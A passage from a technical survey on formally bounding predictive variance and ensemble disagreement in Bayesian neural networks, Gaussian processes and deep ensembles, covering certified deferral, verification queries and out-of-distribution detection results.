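| Squared mean | 0, at $x = -0.5$ | 2.25, at $x = 1$ |

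The mean square and the squared mean differ by 0.25 at every input, so the variance is always 0.25. The upper bound is 2.5 because it subtracts the smallest squared mean from the largest mean square, even though these occur at different inputs. The lower bound is $0.25 - 2.25 = -2$, which is uninformative because variance cannot be negative. The ranges of both quantities are exact here, so a more precise verifier would not help.

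Splitting the region tightens the bounds, but slowly. To prove that the variance lies between 0.2 and 0.3, a verifier would have to cut $[-1, 1]$ into 120 equal pieces. This is easy with one input but infeasible with the 784 pixels of a small image.

The separate bounds also depend on where zero lies on the output scale. Adding 100 to both networks' outputs leaves the variance at 0.25 but raises the upper bound from 2.5 to 402.25. A network that predicts temperature would get a much looser bound in kelvin than in degrees Celsius.

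Subtracting a reference function $r(x)$ from every network removes most of this problem. It doesn't change the variance, so

$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_w\bigl[(f(x,w) - r(x))^2\bigr] - \bigl(\mathbb{E}_w[f(x,w)] - r(x)\bigr)^2 \leq \mathbb{E}_w\bigl[(f(x,w) - r(x))^2\bigr].$$

With $r(x) = x$, the two networks become the constants 0 and 1, so even their separate ranges give exactly 0.25. For a BNN, a sensible reference is the network with each weight set to its posterior mean.

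### Comparing the networks in pairs

Variance also has a form that needs no reference function and subtracts networks only from each other. For $M$ equally weighted networks,

$$V(x) = \frac{1}{M^2} \sum_{i < j} \bigl(f_i(x) - f_j(x)\bigr)^2.$$

Expanding the squares and collecting terms confirms this by giving the mean square minus the squared mean. For the two networks above, $f_1(x) - f_2(x) = -1$, so $V(x) = 1/4$ throughout the region.

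This works only if the verifier bounds the difference directly. Subtracting the separate output ranges, $[-1, 1]$ and $[0, 2]$, gives a difference between $-3$ and 1, so the bounds on the variance are again 0 and 2.25. The verifier has to treat the pair as one larger network that computes the difference, and use linear bounds so that the shared $x$ cancels.

If the difference between networks $i$ and $j$ lies in $[l_{ij}, u_{ij}]$, its square is at most $\max(l_{ij}^2, u_{ij}^2)$. The square is at least 0 if the interval contains zero, and otherwise at least the square of the endpoint nearer to zero. Adding these limits over all pairs of networks (ten pairs for an ensemble of five) bounds the variance.

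With more than two networks, the bound can still be loose, because different pairs can come closest at different inputs. Suppose that

$$f_1(x) = 0, \qquad f_2(x) = x - 0.5, \qquad f_3(x) = -x - 0.5$$

on $[-1, 1]$. Each pair agrees somewhere, at $x = 0.5$, $-0.5$ or $0$, so every pair contributes zero to the lower bound. But the three networks never agree all at once, and the true variance, $\tfrac{2}{3}x^2 + \tfrac{1}{18}$, never falls below 0.056. Cutting the region at $x = 0$ is enough to prove that it is at least 0.028 everywhere, since $f_1$ and $f_2$ differ by at least 0.5 on the left half and $f_1$ and $f_3$ do on the right.

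For a BNN, the sum over pairs becomes an average over two independent draws from the posterior:

$$V(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{w,w'}\bigl[(f(x,w) - f(x,w'))^2\bigr].$$

### Why proving disagreement is harder

An upper bound on variance needs only a range that contains every network's output. If all the outputs at $x$ lie in $[L, U]$, none is further than $(U - L)/2$ from the midpoint. Taking the midpoint as the reference gives

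$$V(x) \leq \frac{(U - L)^2}{4}.$$

In the example with two networks, the fixed range $[-1, 2]$ gives a variance bound of 2.25. Linear bounds that depend on the input, $x \leq f(x, w) \leq x + 1$, give the exact value, 0.25. A class probability lies between 0 and 1, so its variance never exceeds 0.25, and a variance bound of 0.25 is vacuous.

For a Gaussian posterior, weight boxes leave some networks uncovered, and these can account for most of the bound. Suppose the boxes hold 90% of the posterior and all their networks give a class a probability between 0.85 and 0.95. The variance is at most the mean squared distance from the midpoint, 0.9. The covered networks add at most $0.9 \times 0.05^2 \approx 0.002$ to this, and the uncovered ones add at most $0.1 \times 0.9^2 = 0.081$, which happens if they all give a probability of 0. The total of 0.083 is nearly the best bound possible from these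 facts, because a posterior with 90% of its networks at 0.95 and 10% at 0 has a variance of 0.081. For a numerical output with no known limits, the bound is infinite, as it is for the mean.

A lower bound needs evidence that networks really differ. Knowing that all the outputs lie between 0 and 1 is no help, since every network might give 0.5. The verifier has to find two groups of networks whose output ranges do not overlap. If the groups hold shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the posterior and their outputs are at least $d$ apart at every input, the pairwise formula gives

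$$V(x) \geq p_A\, p_B\, d^2.$$

Loose ranges therefore affect the lower bound more than the upper bound. A slightly loose range makes the upper bound slightly too high, but it can close the gap between two groups and reduce the lower bound to zero.

Members of a small ensemble can have large gaps between their outputs. In the earlier example, the two confident networks that disagree give class 1 probabilities at least 0.9 apart throughout the region. Each network is half of the ensemble, so the variance is at least $0.25 \times 0.9^2 \approx 0.20$, close to the maximum of 0.25. Weight boxes in a Gaussian posterior are much less promising. For two boxes of ±2.5 standard deviations in the aircraft collision network, the product $p_A\, p_B$ is at most about $2 \times 10^{-14}$. Wider boxes contain more probability, but they overlap, so their output ranges also overlap and there is no gap between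 them.

The softmax also prevents a lower bound on the variance of the scores from giving a useful lower bound on the variance of the probabilities. Suppose there are two classes, and two networks score class 1 above class 2 by 10 and 20. The variance of the score difference is 25, but both networks give class 1 a probability of nearly 1, and the variance of that probability is about $5 \times 10^{-10}$. An upper bound on the variance of the score difference does give an upper bound for the probability. The probability changes at most a quarter as fast as the score difference, so by the pairwise formula its variance is at most one sixteenth as large.

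### One linear layer with Gaussian weights

Some variances have a formula simple enough to study exactly. Let the output be $w_1 x_1 + \dots + w_n x_n + w_0$, with independent Gaussian weights whose standard deviations are $\sigma_0, \dots, \sigma_n$. Then

$$V(x) = \sigma_0^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{n} \sigma_j^2 x_j^2.$$

The variance does not depend on the means of the weights. If each input has its own interval, the variance is smallest when every $x_j$ is as close to zero as possible and largest when every $x_j$ is as far from zero as possible. For example, let $x_1$ lie in $[1, 2]$ and $x_2$ in $[-1, 1]$, with $\sigma_1 = 0.5$, $\sigma_2 = 1$ and $\sigma_0 = 0.1$. The variance then ranges from $0.01 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.26$ to $0.01 + 1 + 1 = 2.01$, and both limits are exact.

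If the weights are correlated, the formula becomes $V(x) = \tilde{x}^\top \Sigma\, \tilde{x}$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the weights and $\tilde{x}$ is the input with a 1 added for the constant. This function is convex, so standard solvers can find its minimum quickly, which gives the lower bound. The upper bound is harder to compute because the maximum lies at a corner of the region, and a region with $n$ inputs has $2^n$ corners.

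Assuming independent weights can make verification easier, but the variance may then be a poor indicator of where data are lacking, even if its bound is exact. With independent weights, the variance is always smallest at $x = 0$, wherever the training data lie. In Bayesian linear regression with a flat prior and a single input, by contrast, the exact posterior has correlated weights, and its variance is smallest at the average of the training inputs.

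The same formulas cover a deeper network in which only the last layer is random. The features that enter that layer replace the inputs, and ordinary bound propagation gives their ranges. The bounds are no longer exact, because the features may not reach their extremes at the same input.

### Networks with random hidden layers

With one hidden ReLU layer and independent Gaussian weights throughout, the variance at each input still has an exact formula. Let the sum entering hidden neuron $j$ have mean $\mu_j(x)$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j(x)$. The neuron's mean output is then $g(\mu_j, \sigma_j)$, the rectified Gaussian mean from the previous section. Its mean square is

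$$q(\mu, \sigma) = (\mu^2 + \sigma^2)\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \mu\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma).$$

Let the output weight for neuron $j$ have mean $\alpha_j$ and standard deviation $\beta_j$, and let the output constant have standard deviation $\beta_0$. For a given input, the neurons are independent of each other, so their contributions add up:

$$V(x) = \beta_0^2 + \sum_j \Bigl[\beta_j^2\, q(\mu_j, \sigma_j) + \alpha_j^2 \bigl(q(\mu_j, \sigma_j) - g(\mu_j, \sigma_j)^2\bigr)\Bigr].$$

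The last bracket is the variance of a rectified Gaussian. Differentiation shows that, like $q$, it increases with both $\mu$ and $\sigma$. A verifier can therefore bound the variance from above by substituting the largest $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ on the region, and from below by substituting the smallest. It does not need to truncate the weights or subtract values from different inputs.

In the earlier one-weight example, the neuron's output has variance $0.751x^2$ for $x$ in $[1, 2]$. The method gives the exact range, 0.75 to 3.00, whereas bounding the mean and the mean square separately gives 0 to 6.5.

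With two or more hidden layers the formula fails, because neurons in the second layer depend on the same random outputs of the first and are no longer independent. The law of total variance still gives a lower bound. Let $z$ be the outputs of the last hidden layer. The variance of the final output is the average variance that the last layer adds for a given $z$, plus the variance caused by $z$ itself. Dropping the second part, which cannot be negative, leaves

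$$V(x) \geq \beta_0^2 + \sum_j \beta_j^2\, \mathbb{E}[z_j^2] \geq \beta_0^2 + \sum_j \beta_j^2 \bigl(\mathbb{E}[z_j]\bigr)^2.$$

The layer-by-layer methods can bound each $\mathbb{E}[z_j]$ from below over the whole region. The result may certify deferral, but it omits disagreement that arises in the earlier layers, so it will be far too low if most of the disagreement arises there.

For an upper bound, one can apply the backward recursion to the squared output instead of the output. The recursion in *BNN-DP* is valid for any output function with a finite average. The first step back is exact because, for a given $z$, the average squared output is the last layer's squared mean plus its variance, and this sum is quadratic in $z$.

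The next step is the difficult one. *BNN-DP* can handle a new output function if linear functions bound it from above and below. Any tangent to a square lies below it everywhere, but no straight line stays above a square on an unbounded range, so with Gaussian weights the verifier must bound the tails separately. For a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the part of the mean square that comes from values above $a$ is

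$$(\mu^2 + \sigma^2)\bigl(1 - \Phi(t)\bigr) + \sigma(\mu + a)\,\varphi(t), \qquad t = \frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

The tail's contribution to the mean square is finite because Gaussian tails shrink much faster than squares grow, but it can be much larger than the tail's probability. For a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, values above 4 have a probability of 0.00003 but contribute 0.00057 to the mean square. Leaving out the tail would make the upper bound unsound.

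The original problem returns if the verifier bounds the mean square and the squared mean separately and then subtracts them, even if the bound on the mean square is tight. The verifier can again fix this by subtracting a reference network first, which requires running the recursion on both networks together so that the changes they share can cancel.

### Variance bounds for Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions in which the outputs at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A function called the kernel sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs vary together. If the prior variance is the same number $\sigma_p^2$ at every input, the variance after training is

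$$V(x) = \sigma_p^2 - k(x)^\top S\, k(x),$$

where $k(x)$ lists the kernel values between $x$ and the training inputs, and $S$ is a fixed matrix computed from those inputs and the noise level. In regression with a given kernel, the training labels do not affect this variance.

Near the data, the kernel values are large and the variance is small. Suppose $\sigma_p^2 = 1$ and the only training input is at 0, with no noise. For the common kernel $e^{-(x - x')^2/2}$, the variance is $1 - e^{-x^2}$. It lies between 0.63 and 0.98 on $[1, 2]$, so a system that defers when the variance exceeds 0.5 will defer on the whole interval.

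With many training inputs, finding the extremes takes more work. Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, bound each kernel value above and below by linear functions, then treat the kernel values as variables in an optimisation problem. To bound the variance from above, the verifier minimises $k^\top S k$. This is a convex quadratic problem, which standard software solves. (One constraint in the printed version has the wrong sign, but the inequality behind it is correct.)

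For the lower bound, the verifier has to maximise the same expression, which is NP-hard, so Patanè and colleagues compute an upper bound on the maximum instead. They change to new variables in which the quadratic expression is a sum of separate squares, find the range of each variable with two linear programs, and replace each square with a straight line that lies on or above it over that range. A final linear program then gives a sound lower bound on the variance. Certifying deferral is therefore the harder task for GPs but the easier one for a single linear layer, because of the minus sign in the GP formula.

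Both bounds converge to the true extremes as the region shrinks, so a verifier can refine them by splitting the region. *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Classification with Gaussian Processes* (2019) describes how to do this for class probabilities. To find the minimum, the algorithm picks the piece with the lowest lower bound, tightens that bound, and compares it with the values at some points in the piece. If the gap is still too wide, it splits the piece in two. The method reaches any chosen accuracy in finitely many steps. But *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2018) notes that, in the worst case, the computation required grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions.

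Patanè and colleagues use the variance bounds mainly to derive bounds on class probabilities. In one common two-class model, the averaged probability of class 1 is $\Phi\bigl(\mu / \sqrt{1 + V}\bigr)$, where $\mu$ and $V$ are the mean and variance of a score. Higher variance moves this probability towards 0.5, so whether the top probability passes a threshold already depends on the variance. If $\mu$ lies between 1 and 2 and $V$ between 0.5 and 3, the probability lies between $\Phi(0.5) \approx 0.69$ and $\Phi(1.63) \approx 0.95$.

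Cardelli and colleagues studied the predictive variance of Gaussian processes that correspond to infinitely wide ReLU networks, trained on 100 to 2,000 handwritten digits. For each of three test images, they let the pixels in one patch change by up to 0.15, computed the highest variance in that region, and divided it by the variance of the original image. The ratio rose steadily with more training data and fell quickly to a plateau as the number of layers increased from 1 to 10. They suggest that rejecting inputs with high variance becomes less effective for deeper networks.

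Three images are little evidence, and a low ratio is more informative about a deferral rule than a high one. If the ratio is low, no altered image has a variance much above the original's, so a threshold that accepts the original will catch few of the altered ones. A high ratio shows only that some altered image would stand out, and an attacker can choose one that does not. Ruling out such an attack would require a lower bound on the variance of all the images that the GP misclassifies.

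These results also don't transfer to a finite-width BNN without a bound on the difference between the network and the GP. The link between the two is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and a finite network with Gaussian weights generally has non-Gaussian outputs.

### From one Gaussian process to a mixture

*Finite Neural Networks as Mixtures of Gaussian Processes* supplies such an error bound, using a weighted mixture of GPs instead of a single one. The method works forwards through the network, one layer at a time. It replaces the distribution of a layer's outputs with a finite set of points, each assigned the probability of the outputs nearest to it, and passes the points through the activation function. The Gaussian weights of the next layer turn each point into a Gaussian distribution, so the result is a mixture. The algorithm then merges similar components to keep the mixture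 small before moving on to the next layer.

Each replacement adds an error, which the method bounds in the 2-Wasserstein distance. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square difference achievable by pairing draws from one distribution with draws from the other. The method can make the total error as small as desired, but the computation required grows with the depth of the network.

According to the paper, closeness in this distance implies closeness in mean and variance. For a single output, if the distance is at most $\varepsilon$, the standard deviations of the network and the mixture differ by at most $\varepsilon$. For example, if the mixture has a standard deviation of 0.5 at some input and the proved bound on the distance is 0.1, the network's standard deviation there lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and its variance between 0.16 and 0.36. Because the variance of a mixture is simple to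 compute, this gives both an upper bound and the harder lower bound on the network's variance.

The guarantee holds at a finite set of inputs, however, and an attacker can choose an input between them. To cover a region, one also needs a limit on how fast the standard deviation changes. For a ReLU network with independent layers, elementary reasoning gives one. When the input moves a Euclidean distance $\delta$, the standard deviation changes by at most $\Lambda\delta$, where

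$$\Lambda^2 = \prod_{\text{layers } k} \; \sum_{\text{weights } i \text{ in } k} (\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2),$$

with $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ the mean and standard deviation of each weight, leaving out the added constants. The limit is finite although Gaussian weights are unbounded.

This bound is also very loose for images. Consider a network with 784 pixels, 128 hidden neurons and one output, whose weights have typical sizes of 0.05 in the first layer and 0.1 in the second. Then $\Lambda$ is about 18. Changing every pixel by 0.01 moves the image a distance of 0.28, so the bound on the change in standard deviation is about 5. Covering the region with a fine grid would tighten the bound, but the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of pixels. For networks with only a few input variables, as in a simple control task, combining the bound with a grid might give useful variance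 bounds.

### Bounds on whole output distributions

*Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla et al., 2025) bounds the full distribution of a network's output when the inputs are random and the weights are fixed. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions and is linear on each. If the input density is piecewise polynomial, the probability that the output is at most $y$ is a sum of integrals with exact formulas. For other densities and activation functions, the method encloses the true function between simpler ones. The bounds converge to the true distribution as the approximation gets finer. The experiments used three small datasets, on iris flowers, wine and diabetes.

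Such bounds lead directly to variance bounds. If $F(y)$ is the probability that the output is at most $y$, a standard identity gives

$$\operatorname{Var} = 2 \iint_{s < t} F(s)\,\bigl(1 - F(t)\bigr)\, ds\, dt.$$

Substituting the upper bound for $F(s)$ and the lower bound for $F(t)$ gives an upper bound on the variance, and using the lower bound for $F(s)$ and the upper bound for $F(t)$ gives a lower bound. Neither calculation relies on cancellation between large quantities.

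This variance measures the effect of input noise, such as noise from an imprecise sensor, rather than disagreement between networks. Fixing the input and treating the uncertain weights as the random variables would give predictive variance instead. This is possible in principle because the method of Kofnov and colleagues allows products between variables, which a BNN with several random layers requires. The weights would need distributions with finite limits, as in the functional Lagrangian.

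The main obstacle is the number of linear pieces, which can grow like $w^{nL}$ for a network with $n$ random inputs and $L$ layers of width $w$. One of the published examples has two random inputs, whereas the small collision avoidance network has 1,255 uncertain weights. The calculation would also cover only one input $x$ at a time, and extending it to a region would require a bound on how fast the variance changes with $x$, as for the mixtures. It is most realistic for networks with a handful of uncertain weights, where it could show how loose the faster bounds are.

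## Checking disagreement within a finite ensemble

A trained ensemble is a small set of ordinary networks with fixed weights, so verification has to cover only the possible inputs, not a distribution over weights. If the members are combined into one larger network, a verifier built for single networks can check how far they disagree.

### One network with a shared input

*Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (Amir, Zelazny and colleagues, 2022) describes the construction, in which the members receive the same input but have no connections to each other. A final layer can average their outputs or subtract one from another, since both operations are weighted sums.

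The verifier then searches the input region for a counterexample. As *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains, a proof that no counterexample exists is a proof of the property. To certify deferral, the counterexample to look for is an input where the members agree. For $M$ members with numerical outputs $f_1, \dots, f_M$, the query is

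$$\exists x \in X:\quad f_i(x) - f_j(x) \leq d \;\text{ for all } i \neq j.$$

Suppose the verifier proves that, at every input in the region, at least two members' outputs differ by more than $d$. Then a system that defers whenever its members' highest and lowest outputs differ by more than $d$ is certified to defer throughout the region.

The same answer gives a lower bound on the variance. If two outputs are more than $d$ apart, their squared distances from the mean sum to more than $d^2/2$, so $V(x) > d^2/(2M)$. For an ensemble of five and a variance threshold of 0.1, the verifier would set $d = 1$. If it finds an input where the members agree to within 1, the variance could still exceed 0.1, because five outputs within a range of 1 can have a variance of up to 0.24. Variance is quadratic in the outputs, so a solver restricted to linear constraints cannot express the threshold exactly.

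The query must include all the members at once. For example, any two of the three functions from the previous section, $0$, $x - 0.5$ and $-x - 0.5$, agree somewhere on $[-1, 1]$, so checking a single pair cannot certify deferral. But the gap between the highest and lowest of the three is never below 0.5, so the joint query with $d = 0.49$ has no solution. This proves that the variance is above 0.04 everywhere, without splitting the region.

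Proving that a system never defers is easier to split into smaller checks. The verifier can search each pair of members separately for an input where their outputs differ by more than $d$. If it proves that no pair has such an input, all the outputs stay within $d$ of each other and the variance is at most $d^2/4$. An ensemble of five needs ten checks, each on a network only twice the size of one member.

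Verifying the members one at a time discards the constraint that they all receive the same input. The functions $x$ and $x + 1$ from the previous section always differ by 1, but their separate ranges overlap, so the ranges alone cannot rule out agreement. The joint network gives both members the same $x$, so a verifier can prove that they never agree.

The same encoding works for a posterior stored as a finite set of samples, such as those from HMC. The method of Wicker and colleagues bounds each stored network separately and then averages the bounds, so a joint check could give tighter results. The proof covers only the stored samples, so it does not apply to a system that draws new networks from the posterior for every prediction. The joint network also grows with each sample added.

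### Labels, scores and probabilities

For classification, the softmax is difficult for complete solvers to handle because they generally require piecewise linear functions. A verifier can still encode whether the members agree on a label, since a member predicts class $c$ when its score for $c$ is at least as high as its other scores. With $K$ classes, the verifier checks each class $c$ for an input where every member predicts $c$. If no such input exists for any class, at least two members choose different labels at every input.

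Disagreement about the top class also limits the highest averaged probability. For any class, at least one member ranks another class above it and so gives it a probability of at most 0.5. The average over $M$ members is then at most $1 - 1/(2M)$, or 0.9 for five members. This guarantees that a five-member system will defer if it requires more than 0.9 to proceed, but the bound is too loose to guarantee deferral if the system requires only 0.75.

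Averaging the members' scores before the softmax is linear and so easy to verify, but it gives a different result from averaging their probabilities. Suppose one member of a two-class ensemble scores class 1 above class 2 by 10, and another scores it below by 4. The average difference is 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95 for class 1. The members' individual probabilities for class 1 are 0.99995 and 0.018, which average only 0.51. A proof about averaged scores could therefore certify high confidence where a system that averages probabilities would defer.

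### Preventing shared mistakes

Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, studied a deferral rule based on labels. Their "unanimity" ensemble answers only when all its members choose the same class, and otherwise rejects the input. It is robust around an image if no allowed change to the image makes every member choose the same wrong class. This guarantee prevents unnoticed mistakes, but an attacker may still be able to force enough rejections to overwhelm whoever reviews them.

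A simple way to prove that the members never all err at the same input is to find one member that keeps the correct label on the whole region. This can miss robust ensembles. Suppose the input lies between −1 and 1, and one of two members errs only above 0.8 and the other only below −0.8. Neither is robust alone, but they never err at the same input.

Jonas and Evans also verified the average of the members' scores as one network. If the correct class has the highest average score, then for each wrong class at least one member scores the correct class higher, so the members cannot all choose that wrong class. Proving that the average keeps the correct label therefore proves that the unanimity ensemble is robust.

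They tested this on handwritten digits, with pixel changes of up to 0.1 and members that had two convolutional and three fully connected layers. Each member's training made it robust for only some of the digits. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Ensemble | Certified from members separately | Certified from averaged scores | Ordinary images rejected | Ordinary images mislabelled unanimously |
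|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | 77.3 | 78.1 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
| Five members | 84.1 | 85.3 | 8.1 | 0.3 |
| Ten members | 85.4 | 85.6 | 9.7 | 0.1 |

A single network trained to be robust for all digits reached 72.7% and mislabelled 5.0% of ordinary images. The joint check added only 0.2 to 1.2 percentage points here, probably because every digit had a member trained to protect it. Separate checks failed almost completely for a majority vote among five members, where they would need three members to be robust around the same image.

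*Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) considers a different kind of ensemble, which answers with one of its members without the attacker knowing which. The attacker chooses randomly among several ways of changing the images. The paper proves that deciding whether such an attack can reach a given error rate is NP-hard. Its experiments used two or three classifiers, two to four images at a time, and resolutions from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10 pixels. Several proofs took under a minute, but nearly all of them showed only that no attack could make every classifier mislabel every image. The system never compares its members' outputs, so the proofs don't cover disagreement.

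### Choosing members by their shared errors

Amir and colleagues (2022) used verification to choose which networks to put in an ensemble. They trained ten networks on handwritten digits and ten on clothing images. Each had 784 inputs, one hidden layer of 30 neurons and 10 outputs. The digit networks were 96.3% to 96.6% accurate, and an initial ensemble of five reached 97.8%.

They then picked 200 images of the digit 0 that all ten networks labelled correctly, and six limits on the pixel change, from 0.01 to 0.06. For each image, limit and pair of members, the verifier Marabou searched for a mutual error, meaning a single altered image that both members mislabelled. A member's uniqueness score is one minus the share of images on which it has a mutual error with another member, averaged over the other members. At a limit of 0.02, the least unique member of the first ensemble had mutual errors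 in 93 of its 800 queries, a score of 88.4%. It was also the most accurate of the five, so ordinary accuracy would not have identified it as the weakest.

Replacing this member with one that scored 97.9% alongside the other four made the ensemble more robust on 200 random test images, including images of other digits. In a reverse experiment, replacing a highly unique member with a less unique one reduced robustness. The changes hardly affected ordinary accuracy.

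Across both datasets, the verifier found mutual errors in 49,978 of 108,000 queries, while the best of three gradient attacks found 27,703. The verifier's count may be too low because, to save time, the queries covered only the label each network ranked second on the original image. A negative answer therefore does not rule out a mutual error involving a third label.

Mutual errors do not always cause deferral to fail. In one of the paper's examples, an altered 9 makes one network answer 2 and the other 7. Both are wrong, but a system that defers on disagreement would catch the error. It would miss it only if both networks chose the same wrong label.

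The full joint query can be hard to solve. In the study by Amir and colleagues, about 1% of the queries on pairs of digit networks timed out after two hours. When they checked the robustness of the whole ensemble, 35% of the queries timed out after 24 hours, although the five networks had only 150 hidden neurons in total. A practical verifier could first look for two members that disagree throughout the region, and check larger groups only if no pair does.

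### Measuring the largest disagreement

In *Verifying Generalization in Deep Learning*, Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2023) used disagreement to predict which networks would work well under unfamiliar conditions. They assumed that good solutions to a task resemble each other while bad ones differ in many ways, so a network that often disagrees with the others is likely to be bad.

For each pair of networks, they estimate the largest distance between the two outputs on a region:

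$$\alpha(N_1, N_2) = \max_{x \in X}\; \operatorname{dist}\bigl(N_1(x), N_2(x)\bigr).$$

A binary search narrows down this value. Suppose the distance is known to be at most 8 and its true maximum is 3. The verifier first proves that the distance cannot reach 4. It then finds inputs where the distance is at least 2, then at least 3, and finally proves that it never reaches 3.5. After these four queries, the maximum must lie between 3 and 3.5. The published algorithm returns the last value tested, which can be slightly below the true maximum. To certify that a system never defers, one should use the upper end of the final interval instead.

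Each network's disagreement score is its average $\alpha$ with the remaining networks. The algorithm removes the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculates the scores, and repeats until they are similar.

The 2023 paper tested networks on three control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car out of a valley, and setting the rate at which a computer sends data over the internet (Aurora). Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, added networks that learn to sum two of ten numbers. All the networks did well under training conditions. The verifier compared them over much larger input regions. For example, the addition networks had trained on numbers between −10 and 10 and were compared on numbers between −1,000 and 1,000.

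| Task | Inputs | Networks at start | Bad under new conditions | Kept | Bad networks kept | Chance of this by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 16 | 11 | 3 | 0 | 1.8% |
| Car in a valley | 2 | 16 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 18% |
| Aurora | 30 | 16 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 6.3% |
| Addition | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8.3% |

The last column is the probability that the same number of networks, drawn at random, would include no bad ones. No single result is decisive, but random choice would succeed on all four tasks only about once in 59,000 attempts. The addition test was easier than it looks because its ten networks were the five best and five worst of 50 under the new conditions.

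The pole task took 48,000 queries, all of which finished within 12 hours. Aurora took 24,000, and all but 12 finished in that time. Methods that needed less computation were less reliable. On the pole task, a gradient attack matched the verifier's value for only 56 of 120 pairs, and the algorithm kept bad networks when it used the attack's values.

Amir and colleagues also tried choosing the pole controllers by ensemble variance. Of all 560 possible groups of three, the one with the lowest variance on 10,000 random inputs included a bad controller. They take this as evidence for verification, but the bad choice may have more to do with using variance than with the lack of verification. When they estimated the largest pairwise distances from only 1,000 random inputs, the standard version of the algorithm chose the same three controllers as it did with the verifier.

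These studies don't certify a deferral signal, because they search for the largest disagreement on a region, and certifying deferral requires the smallest. A proof that the largest disagreement is below a threshold could certify that a system never defers, but not for the pole and car tasks. In those tasks, the distance counts only inputs where both controllers push in the same direction, so it doesn't limit the disagreement where they push in opposite directions. The studies also used the verifier only to choose controllers, which then act without any check on disagreement. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to have turned this method into a certificate for deferral.

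The selection could even weaken a deferral signal, because an ensemble of the surviving networks will tend to agree on the unfamiliar inputs used to choose them. This is harmless if the networks are right, but agreement alone is weak evidence that they are. In the 2022 results, networks trained separately on the same data often made mistakes on the same altered image.

### Does disagreement reveal unfamiliar images?

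A certificate of disagreement is useful only if the members do disagree on inputs that should go to a person. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, tested this on large images. They trained five ResNet-50 networks, a standard convolutional design, on 200 classes from ImageNet, then tried to detect images from nine other datasets. They measured disagreement by mutual information, the epistemic part of the entropy. These are the AUC values in per cent:

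| Signal | Mean over nine datasets | Photographs of plants and animals (iNaturalist) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of one network | 86.0 | 89.6 |
| Entropy of the averaged prediction | 88.2 | 91.1 |
| Average entropy of the members | 88.1 | 91.7 |
| Mutual information | 83.5 | 82.0 |
| Average energy of the members | 90.2 | 92.4 |

Disagreement was a worse signal than the entropy of a single network. The ensemble improved detection, which agrees with the results of Hofman and colleagues, but mostly through averaging. Xia and Bouganis explain that each member makes different mistakes in telling familiar images from unfamiliar ones, and averaging their signals cancels some of them. Energy, a measure calculated from the scores before the softmax, worked best.

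Disagreement did poorly because the members were often individually unsure about unfamiliar images, which leaves little room for them to differ. With two classes, if every member gives one class a probability of 0.6, the mutual information is at most about 0.02, reached when half of the members favor each class. Two fully confident members with opposite answers would reach 0.69. However, disagreement was the best signal on ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar images selected because they make a network confident. It may therefore still help against an attacker who raises the members' confidence, as long as the members become confident in different labels.

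Later work shows that training can make disagreement more useful. In *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024) trained ensembles on ImageNet to disagree about difficult training images. One ensemble of five gave an average of 1.36 different labels to each familiar image, compared with 4.68 to each unfamiliar image from iNaturalist and 4.11 to each from OpenImages. A conventionally trained ensemble averaged 1.05 labels for familiar images and 1.23 for OpenImages. However, the conventional ensemble's members shared all but their last two layers, so fully separate networks might disagree more.

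The ensemble version that best detected blurred or otherwise corrupted images gave five different labels to almost every image, including familiar ones. A rule that defers whenever labels differ would therefore send almost every image to a person. Rubinstein and colleagues instead use a graded score, which takes the highest probability that any member gives to each class and adds these up across classes. The score averaged 3.98 for familiar images and 4.46 for heavily corrupted ones, so a deferral threshold would have to separate fairly similar values.

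*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) found that mutual information was the best of three measures of epistemic uncertainty for detecting unfamiliar images with networks trained on ImageNet. It compared measures of disagreement with each other, not with ordinary entropy, so its result is consistent with Xia and Bouganis.

Other results suggest that disagreement may fade with more training data or larger networks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) found that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for detection as training data increases, because the posterior narrows even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports that epistemic uncertainty also collapses in larger networks, and suggests that a large network already acts like an ensemble internally. Splitting a large network into parts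 recovered much of the lost disagreement, but the parts were still worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the original network's entropy.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) questions what ensemble disagreement measures at all. It analyses linear models with more weights than training examples. Training changes the weights only in directions that occur in the training inputs, and leaves the rest at their random starting values. If these have standard deviation $s$, the variance of the ensemble's prediction at $x$ is

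$$V(x) = s^2\,\lVert P x \rVert^2,$$

where $Px$ is the part of $x$ that lies outside all the training directions. The paper concludes that disagreement reflects random initialization instead of epistemic uncertainty.

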